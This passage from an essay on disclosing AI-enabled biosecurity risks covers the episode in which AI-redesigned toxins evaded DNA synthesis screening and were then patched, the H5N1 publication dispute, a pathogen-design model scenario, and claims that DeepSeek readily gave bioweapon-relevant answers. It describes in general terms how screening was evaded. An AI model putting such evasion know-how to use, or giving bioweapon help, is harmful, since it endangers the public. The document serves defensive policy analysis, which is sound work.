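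Horvitz and Wittmann quietly showed a paper on the result to a few trusted contacts, including White House officials. One biosecurity official read it at the workshop and told Horvitz he probably didn't want to distribute it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the small group then decided whom else to tell. The group reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. This test helps a finder judge whether telling someone would give them a new ability, but the finder has to check separately whether that person will keep quiet.

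Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, worked out why the software had failed. It looked for long stretches that matched known toxins, and the redesign had broken these up. But the AI tools had kept the parts that mattered most to the protein's structure, so the software could look for those instead. Wittmann recalled that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two.

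That repair dealt with ricin. To test whether it worked more generally, the team redesigned 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. It used three open-source models to generate 76,080 designs and sent them to four developers of screening software, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Around July 2024, once the team was confident in the repairs, it told the consortium's members about the flaw and where to get the updated software.

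Some companies may therefore have used faulty screening for about nine months without knowing it. Telling them at the start would have alerted many more people to a gap that they could not yet close. But once the first patches worked, there was a good case for sending every company a short notice to update, without explaining why.

### How much the repair helped

Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the software flagged nearly all of the 72 proteins in their original form. It did much worse on the redesigned versions. Ticong (2025) reports in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* that it missed every version of ricin in some tests, and that one tool flagged only about 23% of the toxic variants. After the upgrades, average detection rose to 72%.

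*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives a higher figure of 97%, but only for the designs that computer predictions rated more likely to work like the original protein. The 72% apparently covers all the designs. The higher figure matters more because a toxin has to work to cause harm, but it depends on predictions that the team had not checked in a laboratory. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, since the 23% is for a single tool and the later figures are averages.

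### Nearly two years of deciding what to publish

Wittmann said that the team wrote its paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent a year and a half to nearly two years working out what to include. Some experts wanted everything published so that people could build defences, while others saw an information hazard and wanted to withhold the details. The journal *Science* rejected the first version because it described the work too vaguely for anyone to reproduce.

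The solution was to publish the paper and have IBBIS control access to the most sensitive material. The team asked how much each item would help someone who could already download the design tools, and sorted what it withheld into three tiers:

- the redesigned sequences;
- the sequences, together with whether the software had caught them;
- the computer code that produced them.

Applicants must show that they belong to a recognisable institution, or explain why they don't, and say why they want the material. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons so that they can respond. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

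Controlled access allowed the team to be more open in the published paper, which included a lot of information that the December 2024 preprint had left out. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that researchers found the work more convincing than earlier papers on the subject because it contained real data. A finder who sets up controlled access at the start could save much of the time this team spent.

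### Why this case had a patch

The team had found a flaw in screening software made by a few companies. Those companies could repair the flaw and test the repair on their own computers. The design tools stayed online with the same capabilities.

Most biological warnings would not lead to such a fix. For instance, if an open model became good at coaching a beginner through difficult laboratory work, the beginner's DNA order might look the same as before, and better screening software would not help.

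Even the screening repair may not last. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the patched software on redesigned genes cut into short pieces. Two of the four tools reliably detected the pieces without further changes, and updated versions of the other two did better. The study also cites laboratory work on harmless proteins, which suggested that current AI tools struggle to make a protein that both works and looks different enough to escape the patched software. Harmless stand-ins like these are a good way for a finder to check a claim without making anything dangerous.

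If AI tools learn to design working proteins that barely resemble known ones, screening software that relies on resemblance will no longer catch them. Programs that predict what a sequence does are not ready for use. Diggans wants someone to repeat the original study every six months, which would regularly show the industry how fast its protection is weakening.

A repair also protects only the companies that install it. Screening is voluntary in the United States. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to rules that tied federal research funding to screening, but an order by President Trump in 2025 overrode them and left the future of screening uncertain, according to Epstein and colleagues. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. The institute is also one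 of the main organisers of GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, which asks Congress to require screening. Such a law would make future warnings more useful, because more of the companies that received them would have software to update.

### The dispute over H5N1

In 2011 the US government had to decide how to handle biological research whose risks no patch could remove. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely passed from person to person.

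The teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011, on the advice of its biosecurity board, the government asked both journals to publish the main conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board feared that someone might recreate a virus deliberately, or that a less careful laboratory might let one escape.

Many flu scientists disagreed. They argued that health authorities needed to know which mutations to look for in wild and farmed birds, and that the countries that had supplied virus samples could fairly expect to see the results. Some of the details had already circulated among scientists, so removing them from the papers would not have made them secret again.

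A WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The participants saw no practical way to quickly set up a system for sharing the missing details only with people who needed them. At the end of March the American board considered revised versions and changed its position. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, which eased some of the worst fears. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that the government had arranged the meeting to favour publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

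No known attack has used either paper. This is weak evidence that publication was safe, because biological attacks are rare anyway. The better argument for publication was that surveillance laboratories could not look for mutations they didn't know about. They could have received the list of mutations privately, but only if a way to send it already existed.

IBBIS provided such a system in 2025, but its job was easier because only a few specialists need the details of thousands of redesigned toxins. Laboratories in every country with bird flu might have needed to know the H5N1 mutations. When so many people need a detail, controlled access may delay its spread but probably won't prevent it. A finder should therefore work out how many defenders need the sensitive part before promising to keep it secret.

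### A design tool with no quick repair

In one of O'Brien and colleagues' 2024 scenarios, a developer produces a new version of an AI tool that, after further training on pathogen data, can suggest virus designs. Few of the earlier versions' designs worked, but the share that might work has risen with each version. The tool could speed up a weapons programme and produce designs that DNA screening would miss.

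The paper's summary calls the tool open-source, but in the full scenario, biosecurity researchers discover the danger before release. Forecasts in the scenario suggest that many other groups could build, and perhaps publish, a similar model within 6 to 12 months.

The researchers send their report to a coordinator, who passes it to a working group led by the US defence or health department. A military laboratory checks the finding by experiment, and health agencies work out which kinds of pathogen the tool could help to produce. The government and its partners then have several longer-term options, some of which would fail if the weights were already public.

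| Response in the scenario | If the weights are already public |
|---|---|
| Limit the tool to vetted users | Too late for existing copies |
| Attach a signed certificate to each design, showing what the user asked for | Weak, because people can run copies that issue no certificate |
| Develop DNA screening that does not rely only on resemblance | Still useful, but slow |
| Use the tool to help design vaccines and antibodies | Still useful, but slow |
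| Monitor this tool and similar ones | Still useful, and can start at once |

Six to twelve months is too short to finish most of this work, but a warning about such a tool can change what governments fund and which diseases researchers study first. The finder should therefore ask for decisions that officials can make within weeks, such as who will be responsible for the problem, which virus families to prioritise and when to test the next version.

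The developer may not be much help. Only a handful of biological design tools have any safeguards, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. Some biological design tools come from small academic groups that are unlikely to have a security team to handle reports.

Benjamin Trump and colleagues suggest that a private period before a model's release should end when defenders complete a specific task, such as updating a screening method or validating a diagnostic test. They consider 30 days, the limit in the White House's June 2026 order, a poor measure of whether biological defenders are ready. If the weights were already public, the private period would also need a deadline, after which the finder could tell the public that the danger exists but still withhold the method.

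### What companies say about their rivals

AI companies sometimes warn publicly about a competitor's model. In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the *ChinaTalk* podcast that DeepSeek had done worse than almost any other model in one of Anthropic's biological safety tests. He said it readily gave information relevant to bioweapons that was hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous in this way yet, but said they might become so.

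The subject was important because DeepSeek had published R1's weights the month before. But Amodei did not say exactly which version Anthropic had tested, how many questions it had asked or how other models had scored. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and in January Amodei had called for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Listeners could not tell how much of the warning reflected those interests.

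The claim also did not separate weak safeguards from dangerous capability, a problem that later affected CAISI's biological test of GLM-5.2. A DNA company or health laboratory would need to know about the capability in enough detail to decide what to do.

Amodei may have been right, and he had good reason not to read out the questions. Anthropic could still have published which version of the model it tested, the number of questions, how experts judged the answers and how its own models scored with their safeguards off. It could also have given the questions privately to an evaluator and asked the evaluator to publish whether it got the same result. Companies have since given more evidence in similar cases. OpenAI explained how it compared gpt-oss with rival open models in biology, and Anthropic published success rates for GLM-5.3's cyberattacks.

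Even a well-documented score needs careful wording. Hersman cites a test in which leading models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. A company that publishes a rival's score on such a test should state that limit in the same sentence, because many readers will see only the headline.
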